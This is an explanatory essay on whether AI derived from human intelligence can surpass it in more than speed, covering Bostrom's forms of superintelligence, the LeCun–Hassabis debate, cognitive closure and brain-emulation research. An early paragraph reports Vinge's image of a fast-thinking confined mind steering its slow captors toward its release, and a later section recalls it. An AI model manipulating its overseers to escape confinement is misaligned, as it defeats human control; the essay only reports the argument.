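# Can AI built from human intelligence exceed it in more than speed?

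## The question, its terms and the argument for speed only

Human-derived AI is artificial intelligence that gets its abilities from humans. Engineers might copy the human brain, train a program to imitate people, or train it first on data that people produced and then let it learn from something else. Many of the best-known AI systems are human-derived, including the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which first learned to predict human writing.

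The speed-only thesis is the claim that AI built from human intelligence can exceed humans in speed but not in the kinds of things it can work out. If it is true, people could in principle reach any of the AI's results themselves, given enough time. Human intelligence came from one evolutionary history, that of a social, tool-using ape, and some conclude that a machine built from it can only do the same things faster. Others hold that a learning system can acquire abilities that no human ever evolved.

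### Faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished a faster mind from a better one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, and he asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their release. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed, though he admitted that he found it hard to describe one exactly. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

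Running a dog's mind faster would presumably not give it human insight, because the limit lies in how the mind is organised, and extra time doesn't change that. Vinge added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be a different matter. Much of the disagreement over human-derived AI concerns this possibility, because training a machine on new experience may amount to rewiring it. The analogy is also weaker for people. Unlike a dog, a person with a thousand years would write things down, build instruments and return to old results, so a thousand years of human thought might produce much that nobody knows today.

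In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom later distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, a system that can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (a little under nine hours).

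A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people live there at once. For the speed-only thesis, this form is close to plain speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do at least as well as any collective one, except possibly a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches.

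The speed-only thesis rules out quality superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that the idea is murky and explains it by comparing ordinary people with other animals and with people who have congenital amusia. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people have, and human instructors have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively, yet none of these animals has complex structured language or much abstract reasoning. Neither speed nor numbers seems to explain the gap. People with amusia cannot recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects, so ordinary human abilities evidently depend on specialised circuitry. There may therefore be "possible but non-realized cognitive talents" that no human has but that a system with no more computing power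 than a human brain could have.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's book, argues that he never settles what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it. The criticism seems fair, and it matters most for quality. The comparison with dolphins is evidence that differences in kind exist below the human level. It is weaker evidence that they could exist above it, and it gives no way to recognise a mind that surpasses ours in kind.

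In Bostrom's terms, all forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. They differ in "direct reach", the problems each can solve without first making a better mind. The speed-only thesis concerns direct reach. If a fast copy of a human spent subjective centuries designing a cleverer successor, the copy would not refute the thesis, but the successor might.

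### The argument in three premises

The argument for the thesis runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is specific to its evolutionary history. It has the strengths that natural selection favoured in one lineage, and limits to match.
2. A system modelled on human intelligence inherits those limits.
3. Machine hardware adds only speed.

Therefore human-derived AI can do what humans can do, faster, and nothing of another kind.

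*Why machines may never be smarter than us*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, makes a similar argument. The writer holds that AI systems do not learn in very new ways and that the information they have is no different from ours. When a computer solves a dataset that people have not, the writer says, "This doesn't mean that the automation was smarter, just that it was faster." In the main example, chess, the writer grants that a program may beat the world champion, but only because it had the resources to test more untried plays, and adds that people soon understood the new strategies and used them in their own games.

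The first premise could fail because evolution produced brains that learn. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the prospects of general AI, says that slow natural selection gave rise to a second, faster process, learning within a lifetime. People can prove theorems about prime numbers, even though doing so never helped their ancestors have more children. What evolution selected for may therefore be a poor guide to what a human mind can learn. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree publicly about how specialised human intelligence is.

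Even if the first premise is false, the conclusion could still be true. If human intelligence is completely general, so that a person with enough time could work out anything that any mind could, then a machine has little left to be better at except speed. There are therefore two incompatible arguments for the speed-only thesis. In one, humans are narrow and their machines inherit the narrowness. In the other, humans are so general that nothing is beyond them. An opponent needs a position in between, where human intelligence is limited enough to be exceeded in more than speed, yet humans can start a process that produces an intelligence that exceeds it.

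### Three ways to derive a machine from humans

Whether machines inherit human limits depends on what "modelled on" means. The argument that they do is strongest where engineers copy the brain itself, because an emulation reproduces the neurons and their connections, and with them whatever limits the brain's organisation imposes. The philosopher David Chalmers has a related reason to expect little more than speed from copying. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2016) distinguishes a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. According to a report in The New Atlantis on one of his talks, he holds that an intelligence explosion requires an "extendible method", roughly a way of making minds that one can keep improving to get smarter ones, and that brain emulation is not such a method.

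Imitating behaviour is a different procedure, which works by training a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The network only loosely resembles real neurons. Training sets the weights. The network produces an output, a formula scores it, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The computer repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

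In imitation learning, the score measures how well the network reproduces what demonstrators did, such as the move a chess player chose in a given position. Next-token prediction applies the same idea to text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the average penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The model scores best when its probabilities match the way people write, including their mistakes.

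That gives the second premise some support, since human behaviour is the target. But the training constrains only the outputs, so the network need not produce them the way a brain does. The data also usually come from many people, none of whom knew everything the data contain.

The premise is weakest for systems that start from human data and then learn from something else. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. A program playing a board game against itself can receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In mathematics, a checker can reward a correct answer. Neither reward depends on whether a human would have acted the same way. The human data still affect where the search begins, and so which discoveries are easy to reach, but they no longer determine what counts as success.

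### Whether hardware adds only speed

Speed comes first in Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds. Neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Other items on the list are harder to reduce to speed. Nerve fibres conduct signals at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain must be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. An electronic system under the same constraint could be the size of a dwarf planet. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information, and Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might directly grasp relationships that people can handle only by laborious calculation. Engineers could also edit and duplicate digital minds, some of which could share memories.

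Two comments under *Superintelligence 5* raise doubts about the example of memory. The first is that a sheet of paper already extends human working memory, at least as storage. But writing down nine items does not let anyone hold all nine in mind at once. The second is that a larger memory may require much more processing. If a mind has to try its items in every order, five items give 120 orders and nine give 362,880. The extra processing is a reason to doubt that a larger memory would be practical, but it leaves open what a mind could do with one.

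In a critique of Chalmers published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argued that machines already far exceeded the human mind in computing power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent, so a lack of either could not be the problem. The machines he had in mind are long out of date, but his reasoning still exposes a gap in the third premise, which concerns only hardware. If speed does not supply intelligence, something else must, and in a trained system the obvious candidate is learning. To reach its conclusion, the speed-only argument needs the stronger premise that hardware, new data and further learning add nothing except speed.

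### Three tests for more than speed

Under the time test, a machine's advantage is one of speed if an ordinary human would succeed at the same task with far more time. The test needs care because, in one sense, a human always would. A person with enough paper can work by hand through the steps of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that can carry out any computation. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, drawing on one of Bostrom's own notes, asks whether a quality superintelligence would then be anything more than a radically faster human.

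The best reply in that discussion is that someone still has to find the right procedure. A monkey with an extremely fast computer may still have no idea how to use it to get the bananas it wants. The time test therefore allows the person paper, existing human knowledge and centuries of time, but not a copy of the program's instructions. Another reply is that extra speed shortens every task smoothly, whereas a better method can suddenly make certain tasks feasible. So a sudden change is a sign of a better method, but an imperfect one, since a much faster search through possible designs can look just like a jump in quality.

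Comparing AI with an "ordinary human" also assumes that the right comparison is with an individual. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) objects to measuring AI against individuals at all, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. That is a good reason to also compare AI with what a community of specialists could do over decades. A system that outdoes one person but not the community may have only the advantages of speed and numbers.

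The information test is whether the system uses information that humans cannot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists bats, calculators and chess programs as superhuman in narrow domains. The bat passes this test and the calculator does not, because anyone can do a calculator's sums with time, but no amount of time lets an unaided person hear a bat's sonar. An advantage like the bat's is more than speed, though it may not involve better reasoning, since a person with an instrument that turned the echoes into a picture might do as well.

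The concept test is whether the system uses concepts that humans lack, and it comes closest to what Bostrom means by quality. He suspects that some problems require new "representational frameworks" too deep or complicated for people to discover or use effectively. One comment under *Superintelligence 5* gives an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a "codic cortex" that would model running code much as the visual system models a scene. Human programmers have only sloppy models of what their code does and find many of their errors afterwards. Evidence is hard to get because researchers must look inside a network or infer its concepts from its behaviour.

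People sometimes learn such a concept after a machine has found it. The Dalhousie post takes this, in the case of chess, as a sign that the machine was never smarter. Later learning weakens the claim that there is an absolute barrier, a concept that human minds cannot hold. But it does not weaken the claim that the machine had the greater ability, since a student can follow a proof in an afternoon without equalling the mathematician who discovered it.

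In games the evidence often comes as an Elo rating, a score devised by the physicist Arpad Elo from which one can compute the expected result between two players. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal players expect 0.5 each, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S* is the actual score and *K* is a constant that sets the size of the adjustment. Only differences between ratings have a meaning, and only among players linked by games against each other or against common opponents. A rating also leaves out how a player wins. Chess programs generally gain points when they have more time per move, so a high rating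 alone cannot separate speed from judgement. A program's results with very little computation per move tell more.

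## LeCun and Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

The speed-only argument starts from the premise that human intelligence is specific to its evolutionary history. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about that premise in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, thinks it is extremely general. LeCun has since co-written a paper that starts from the same premise but concludes that AI can exceed human intelligence in more than speed.

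### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun spoke first, objecting on a podcast that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, when humans only seem general to themselves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His reason, quoted in Fast Company (2025), is that humans are general across the problems they can imagine, but there are many they cannot imagine.

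His example was chess. Humans are bad at it, he said, because exploring the tree of possible moves takes speed and memory, and the brain has too little of both. This is an awkward example to use against the speed-only thesis, because it explains the machine's advantage mostly by speed. A person who could search as fast as a computer, with as much memory, would presumably play as well. (Whether the best chess programs really win that way is a separate question.)

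Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in the AI literature means acting intelligently in every computable environment. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains are approximate Turing machines in this sense, and so are AI foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

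The blogger vinidlidoo explains in *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)* that Hassabis meant brains are Turing complete, meaning that they can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory. But Turing completeness covers only the ability to follow a procedure that somebody has already found, which requires "no insight or ingenuity" by the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hassabis wrote of *learning* anything computable, which is a stronger claim because a system that can execute any program may have no practical way to learn most of them.

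A writer who publishes as niplav doubts that Turing completeness is a useful notion at all. Under exactly the right circumstances, niplav argues, even a tulip could execute arbitrary programs by growing towards the right stimuli and knocking the right things over. The tulip would need somebody to arrange its surroundings, but the human also relies on somebody to provide a room full of pens and paper. The tulip example is a joke, but it shows that Turing completeness does not distinguish good problem solvers from hopeless ones. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are better evidence for his view, since people developed both without instructions.

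Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun then called the disagreement largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems under real constraints and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

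The two men were largely talking about different conditions, Hassabis about unlimited resources and LeCun about limited ones. The time test from the previous section allows a person centuries and plenty of paper, so it is closer to Hassabis's conditions. But centuries are still finite, and "inefficient" can mean more than slow. Suppose the work doubles with each element added to a problem, as it does in a search through every combination of yes-or-no choices. A machine a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more elements in the same time, because 2^30 is about a billion. To get much further, it needs a better method, and for many such problems nobody knows of one that either people or machines could use.

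LeCun and Hassabis agreed more about current technology. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said that existing AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, and LeCun said that large language models would not lead to it. But in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that human-level machine intelligence is possible, and also called humans highly specialised.

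### Counting the functions a brain can compute

LeCun gave figures for his fraction in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the visual cortex receives a million bits from one eye. Recognising a pattern, such as a cat, means answering yes or no to every possible string of bits, and a rule that does this is a Boolean function. LeCun asked how many of these functions a visual cortex could compute.

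Two fibres, for example, can produce four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11). A function assigns a yes or a no to each pattern, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions. Three fibres produce eight patterns and 256 functions. In general, *n* fibres produce 2^*n* patterns and 2^(2^*n*) functions. A million fibres therefore produce 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, and 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The interview transcript gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions, but this is the number of patterns. The correct number is far larger, which greatly strengthens LeCun's case.

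The other half of the calculation is an upper limit on the number of functions brains can compute. If a brain has 10^14 synapses (the junctions between neurons) and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the whole brain can be described in 3.2 × 10^15 bits. Two brains with the same description compute the same function, so all possible brains of this kind can compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions between them. Written as a decimal, the fraction of all functions that they can compute would begin with about 3 × 10^301,029 zeros.

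The calculation behind LeCun's conclusion that we are "ridiculously specialized" doesn't depend on evolution or biology. There are at most 2^*S* machines that *S* bits can fully describe, including their memory, so together they compute at most 2^*S* functions. To cover every function of *n* inputs, *S* has to be at least 2^*n*. A machine that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would still have too few bits for a 17 by 17 grid of black or white squares, which has 2^289 patterns, or about 10^87. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits to describe, 200 times fewer than the figure for the brain, so if the count measures specialisation, the model is more specialised than we are.

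Hassabis can also accept the count, because it assumes a fixed amount of memory. A Turing machine has an endless tape, which has room for any single function written out as a table.

The larger weakness is that almost all of these functions are tables of yeses and noes with no pattern, and nobody has a reason to compute one. A fraction of *all* functions is therefore little evidence about the useful ones. For his argument to bear on the speed-only thesis, LeCun needs a function that has some structure and that another system can learn but people cannot.

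LeCun offers a candidate in his interview, a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. All the information still arrives, but neighbouring points in the world end up far apart in the visual cortex. Neurons there connect mostly to nearby neurons, so LeCun expects that the child would never see as well as other people do. Nobody has done this to a child, but in an experiment published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur rerouted the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals learned to see with it. This shows impressive flexibility, but the rerouted fibres kept much of their order, which LeCun's device would destroy.

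A simple artificial network in which every first-layer unit receives every input has no built-in information about which inputs are neighbours, so it learns from a shuffled signal exactly as well as from a normal one. There is therefore at least one structured task that a standard kind of program could learn and a human visual system probably could not. The example is modest, because a patient person with paper could work out which fibres tend to be active together and reconstruct the picture, though they would still never *see* the scrambled scene. Under the time test, the network's advantage is then only speed.

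LeCun's other example is a gas, which physicists describe by a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, treating the rest of what its molecules are doing as entropy. He said there might be strong structure in that motion that we are not wired to perceive. This is possible, but he gave no evidence for it.

### A paper that turns the premise around

LeCun and three co-authors developed the claim into a position paper in February 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world. Some people call humans general because an ordinary adult can plan, move about, handle objects and reason abstractly. LeCun and his co-authors answer that this definition is circular, because it measures generality by what humans can do. Others call humans general because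 a person can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The co-authors reply that people adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. They consider Magnus Carlsen good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is no longer difficult.

They would replace artificial general intelligence with superhuman adaptable intelligence as the field's goal. A system would have it if it could learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills, which is different from the speed in "speed superintelligence". A machine that learned within a week a skill no person could learn in a lifetime would have a new ability, rather than a faster version of an old one.

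The paper argues that machines will be most valuable where human judgement is unreliable. People rely on rules of thumb that suited ancestral conditions but cause errors in modern ones, so the paper suggests building specialised AI systems for statistics with many variables, optimisation under constraints and modelling complex mechanisms. One of its examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

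The first premise of the speed-only thesis can be used against it. If human abilities are only a small part of the useful ones, there are many useful abilities that people lack. The thesis then depends on its second premise, that a system modelled on human intelligence inherits its limits. Goldfeder and colleagues point to self-play, evolutionary search and exploration in simulation as ways for a system to surpass people without imitating them. A defender of the thesis can fairly answer that such systems are not modelled on human intelligence. AlphaFold learned from protein data that laboratories had collected, so it refutes the idea that machines can add only speed, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that start from human behaviour.

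The paper is sceptical about machines that start from human text, and claims that the errors of language models grow exponentially with the length of what they generate. LeCun reasons in his lectures that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* tokens are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1 per cent, this is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent for 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the whole output. It doesn't apply to a model that goes back and corrects a mistake, or that has several good ways of continuing.

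The paper's case for specialists over generalists also has a gap. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. The theorem holds that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every string of zeros and ones is equally likely, no rule for predicting the next digit can be right more than half the time on average. The paper adds that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but the paper concedes that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure. It also doesn't define the "utility" of tasks outside the human range, and without a definition one cannot say how many of those tasks are worth being able to do.

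### Kelly and Chollet in 2017

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made some of the same points in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. In his view, human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds will not be either. He expected engineers to produce many unfamiliar kinds of thinking and believed these would be valuable because they were unlike ours. Kelly therefore rejected both superhuman AI and the idea that machines will only do human thinking faster.

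Minds can be compared even if intelligence has many dimensions, because one mind can be ahead of another on every dimension, or on all those that a given problem requires. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and colleagues, had parodied arguments like Kelly's a few weeks earlier by pretending to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, partly because "largeness" is too vague to measure. Size does have several dimensions, but a cargo ship is still bigger than a person. Kelly's argument still supports a weaker claim, that a machine may be far ahead of us in one respect and behind in another.

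François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google who later designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in the same year. He too relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, arguing that intelligence is always specialised in some set of problems and that the human brain is specialised in being human. He argued that a new human brain put into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably die within days. He also argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that even a very good brain achieves little without them.

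Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a reply at the end of 2017 that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, nearly all of which are chaotic, while our world has a great deal of order. A mind that is good at finding the kinds of order our world contains can be good at an enormous range of tasks. Humans are far more general than chimpanzees in this sense, and they went to the Moon even though natural selection never trained them to. The reply also answers Goldfeder and colleagues. It does not show that humans are as general as a mind can be, and Yudkowsky doesn't think they are.

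Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss. It implies that a machine should be compared with a whole culture, as the previous section also suggested. But it gives little support to the speed-only thesis, because a machine can draw on that culture too. A program trained on most of what people have written starts with far more of our external intelligence than any one person absorbs.

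### Problems that an evolved mind might never solve

A much older version of the first premise comes from philosophy. Since the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky has distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which we may never be able to solve. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky says that humans are animals too, and that it would be strange if our biology gave us abilities without also giving us limits.

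The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because neither introspection nor the study of the brain gives us a concept that connects the two. Introspection shows us only consciousness, and when we study the brain we find only cells and signals. McGinn insisted that nothing supernatural is involved, and that a different sort of mind might find the answer easy.

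Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals fails because humans have language. A monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas we understand the questions that McGinn calls closed. This weakens the analogy but doesn't settle the matter, because people have often stated a problem clearly and then gone centuries without solving it, and some of those problems are still open. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue more carefully in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn shows at most that we might never feel that we grasp the answer. They say we might still find the correct theory and use it, with the help of mathematics, instruments and other extensions of the mind. Physicists already do something like this with quantum mechanics. The physicist David Deutsch goes further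 and holds that human minds can explain anything that any mind could.

If McGinn is right, an exact copy of a human brain would be unable to understand the same things we can't, however fast it ran. But the idea of closure makes sense only if another kind of mind could understand those things, so it presupposes that something like quality superintelligence is possible. A trained network might be such a mind if it forms concepts differently enough from us. Even then, people might not be able to recognise its answer. A mechanical checker can confirm a mathematical proof that no human understands, but there is no such check for a theory of consciousness.

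### What evolution did constrain

A more ordinary reason to expect limits in an evolved brain is that improving one trait often worsens another. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, explains the limits of human cognition by such trade-offs. A baby with a larger head would need a mother with a wider pelvis, which would make it harder for her to walk. Drugs that improve attention tend to help people who have trouble concentrating and can make others perform worse. People with extraordinary memories sometimes struggle with abstraction or cannot stop reliving the past. A brain with average traits may therefore be better overall than one with extreme traits.

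In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg looked for the exceptions by asking, of any drug or other proposed way to enhance humans, why evolution had not already made the same improvement. There are three kinds of good answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. We may value something, such as a talent for mathematics, that did little for reproduction. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, because it works by small steps that must each be beneficial, and because it builds only with what cells can produce.

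All three answers apply to software, though to different degrees. Skull size at birth does not constrain a computer, and it may have constrained us less than people once thought. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth comes when it does because the mother's metabolism can't support a larger fetus. The brain also more than triples in size after birth.

Energy limits both brains and data centres, but at very different levels. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and for most of human history people had to find the food to supply it. A large data centre draws several million times as much power as a brain. Its owners care about the cost of electricity, but that constrains them much less than famine constrained people.

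Slow neurons affect how a brain has to work as well as how fast it runs. A neuron that fires 200 times a second can take part in at most 100 successive steps in half a second, and people recognise a face in less time than that. The brain therefore has to do an enormous number of things at once, in very few steps. A computer can take billions of steps one after another, which makes long chains of exact calculation practical. An emulated brain would run faster but keep the brain's shallow, parallel design, while a trained network might have a different one.

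Some of the trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe also apply to machines, because they come from the task rather than from biology. Machine learning has a version of the problem with memory. A network that memorises its training examples too exactly does badly on new ones, and a network that learns a new task often loses the ability to do an old one. But while a person has to live with one set of compromises, an engineer can build one system with a narrow focus and another with a broad one, and run whichever suits the problem. Evolution's influence on human data is harder to escape by changing the machine, because people have written mostly about what their senses and interests let them notice.

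### Whether the brain is already close to the best design

An opposing view is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems and has left engineers little to add. The physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli offers some support for this view in a *Daedalus* essay, where he writes that biological intelligence keeps advantages of many orders of magnitude over AI (Ganguli, 2026). But he expects engineers to go "beyond evolution" by running neural algorithms on quantum hardware.

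The brain's estimated energy efficiency depends on how much computation we think it does. In a report, Open Philanthropy found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, but stressed that the science is far from settled. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second on its 20 watts, it is about 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip. At the top of the range it is 3,500 times as efficient, and at the bottom the chip is nearly three times as efficient as the brain. These estimates are too uncertain to show how close the brain is to a physical limit.

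Even if it were very close, efficiency per watt would not limit ability, because machines can use more watts. Efficiency per watt also doesn't measure how well the brain uses the operations it performs. Someone who adds two ten-digit numbers in their head may need ten seconds, which at 10^15 operations a second comes to 10^16 operations. A pocket calculator needs a few thousand at most. The brain may well be hard to beat at seeing, walking and understanding other people, because natural selection improved its methods for these over a very long time. There was no such pressure for arithmetic, so the brain wastes nearly all the operations it spends on it.

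## A human brain copied into a computer and run faster

Nobody has made a whole brain emulation of a human. Of all the kinds of AI built from human intelligence, such a copy would best fit the thesis that they can exceed it only in speed. A perfect copy would have the thoughts the original would have had, and faster hardware would only produce them sooner.

A program can sound like a person without being a copy of one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation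 would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

### How to copy a brain

Researchers begin by recording activity in a living brain to learn how its neurons respond to signals. After death, they map the wiring. They usually fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Finally, programmers turn the map into equations. In a simple model, a neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks some of the charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the electrical changes in each.

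A connectome alone doesn't determine how the neurons behave. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry, which affects how strongly it transmits. Recordings of neural activity could supply the missing information, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, only about half have been recorded at once.

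A brain also changes its own connections as it learns, and most models leave this out. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that a copy with fixed connections could process information but not form new memories, and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner needs years in which each day's thought builds on the last, and a copy that cannot learn could not build on its earlier thoughts this way, however fast it ran.

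### Flies, mice and the human brain

The best brain maps are of insects. Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and other partners mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain presented the map in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (September 2026). It has about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026).

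A few months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a complete emulation, but the company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Only a few of the brain model's signals control the body, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each affects actions such as turning. The legs are moved by separate controllers that learned to imitate real flies. The fly's eyes hardly influence what it does, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

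Copying the brain without the body may also leave out part of what controls behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how a fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of the fly's behaviour.

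Researchers have built large models of mammal brains but have not copied one. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku, as Dueweke (2025) reports. According to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), the computer took about 32 seconds to calculate one second of activity. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the model cannot be a copy of any individual mouse's cortex. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole.

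Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) that a human brain emulation is likely "in the next few decades". He thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars.

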